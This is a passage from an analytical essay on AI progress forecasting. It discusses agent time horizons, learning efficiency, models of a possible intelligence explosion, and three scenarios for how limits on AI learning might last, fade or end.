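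These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. Some tasks that employees give to agents may be impossible, as Naam's critics pointed out. If one in ten were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Success falls only from 80% to 46% as tasks get roughly 15 times longer, so many failures must have causes other than length, perhaps including unclear instructions or missing knowledge of the company's systems. An employee would pick up much of that knowledge within weeks.

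Models are still improving at tasks that are hard to check, even though they are worse at them. Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks. GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a realistic test of legal work in March 2026, but GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. On a test that compares models' ratings of conceptual arguments with those of experts, models will reach the experts' level in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. But these results compare successive models, so they measure how well developers improve models, not how much a deployed model learns from a day's work.

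### How forecasting models treat learning

In the AI 2027 scenario, automated research solves the problem of inefficient learning. According to a reader's comment on Patel's December essay, developers in the scenario first go from updating their models every few months to every month, then every week. Partway through 2027, faster research produces a better, more human-like learning method. The commenter still expects something like this but thinks it will take longer. On this view, slow learning delays AI progress only if it also slows the research that would fix it.

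METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a METR researcher's simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which estimates when AI will have automated nearly all AI research. That date roughly marks the end of Forethought's first phase. The estimate doesn't cover how long AI systems would then take to learn other jobs, so anyone who treats it as a date for the automation of all work is also making an assumption about how quickly they would learn them.

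Other models calculate whether an explosion would happen at all. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop with three stages:

more capable AI → more research labour → more total research effort → more capable AI

Learning efficiency can affect two of these stages. Models that learn new techniques slowly supply less useful labour, and if training data is hard to improve, the same effort produces less progress. The middle stage depends mostly on whether researchers have enough computing power for experiments.

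Forethought's forecasts summarise the strength of the loop in a number called r, which is how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1. A fixed handicap slows progress but doesn't change r, while a handicap that keeps growing reduces it. Forethought's main worry about r is that some improvements work only in larger training runs, which need more computing power. If training runs can't grow, algorithms might improve half as fast. That would halve r, for example from 1.6 to 0.8, which is too low for an explosion.

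After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. Even without one, he expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times faster.

### If the limits last, fade or end suddenly

In the contracts example, training cost $10 million and saved $10 per use, so it paid for itself after a million uses. If a system learned as cheaply as the laboratory employee, training would cost $2,000 and pay for itself after 200 uses. We can compare three scenarios, in which the cost of training never falls below $10 million, halves every year, or suddenly drops to $2,000.

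| | The limits last | They fade slowly | They end suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses needed to repay training after three years | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 200 |
| After ten years | 1,000,000 | About 1,000 | 200 |
| Common work that is easy to check | Automated | Automated | Automated |
| Work particular to one workplace | Mostly done by people | Automated in large firms first | Automated as fast as firms allow |
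| A five-year drug trial | Five years | Five years | Five years |

If the limits last, developers can keep adding common skills, so a forecaster can still expect time horizons to grow and AI companies to earn far more. AI may even automate most AI research. But forecasts for other jobs should depend on how often each skill comes up and how soon someone records it. In that case, Reed would be largely right that broad superintelligence has to wait for deployment.

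If the limits fade slowly, there will be no single date when AI learns to do jobs as people do. Automation would spread from skills that a whole industry needs to those of a large firm, and later to those of a small team. There may already be a sign of this. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict a fixed collection of its own code. The models' errors, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. More efficient learning would have this effect, but so would larger models or more training data that resembles the code, and we can't tell from the figures which was responsible.

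If the limits end suddenly, past trends will be a poor guide to future progress. A company that found an efficient learning algorithm could use it on the experience that copies of its AI were already collecting, and every skill that had been too rare to be worth teaching might become worth teaching at once. Todd thinks researchers could find such an algorithm in as little as a year, because it is probably easy to check whether a system learns efficiently. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a new kind of AI to go from unimpressive to superhuman with very little further research, possibly before anyone has deployed it. In that case, people would not be warned by seeing businesses gradually adopt it.

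METR's 3.6-month doubling time fits all three possibilities, because its tests don't measure what a model learns from one task to the next.
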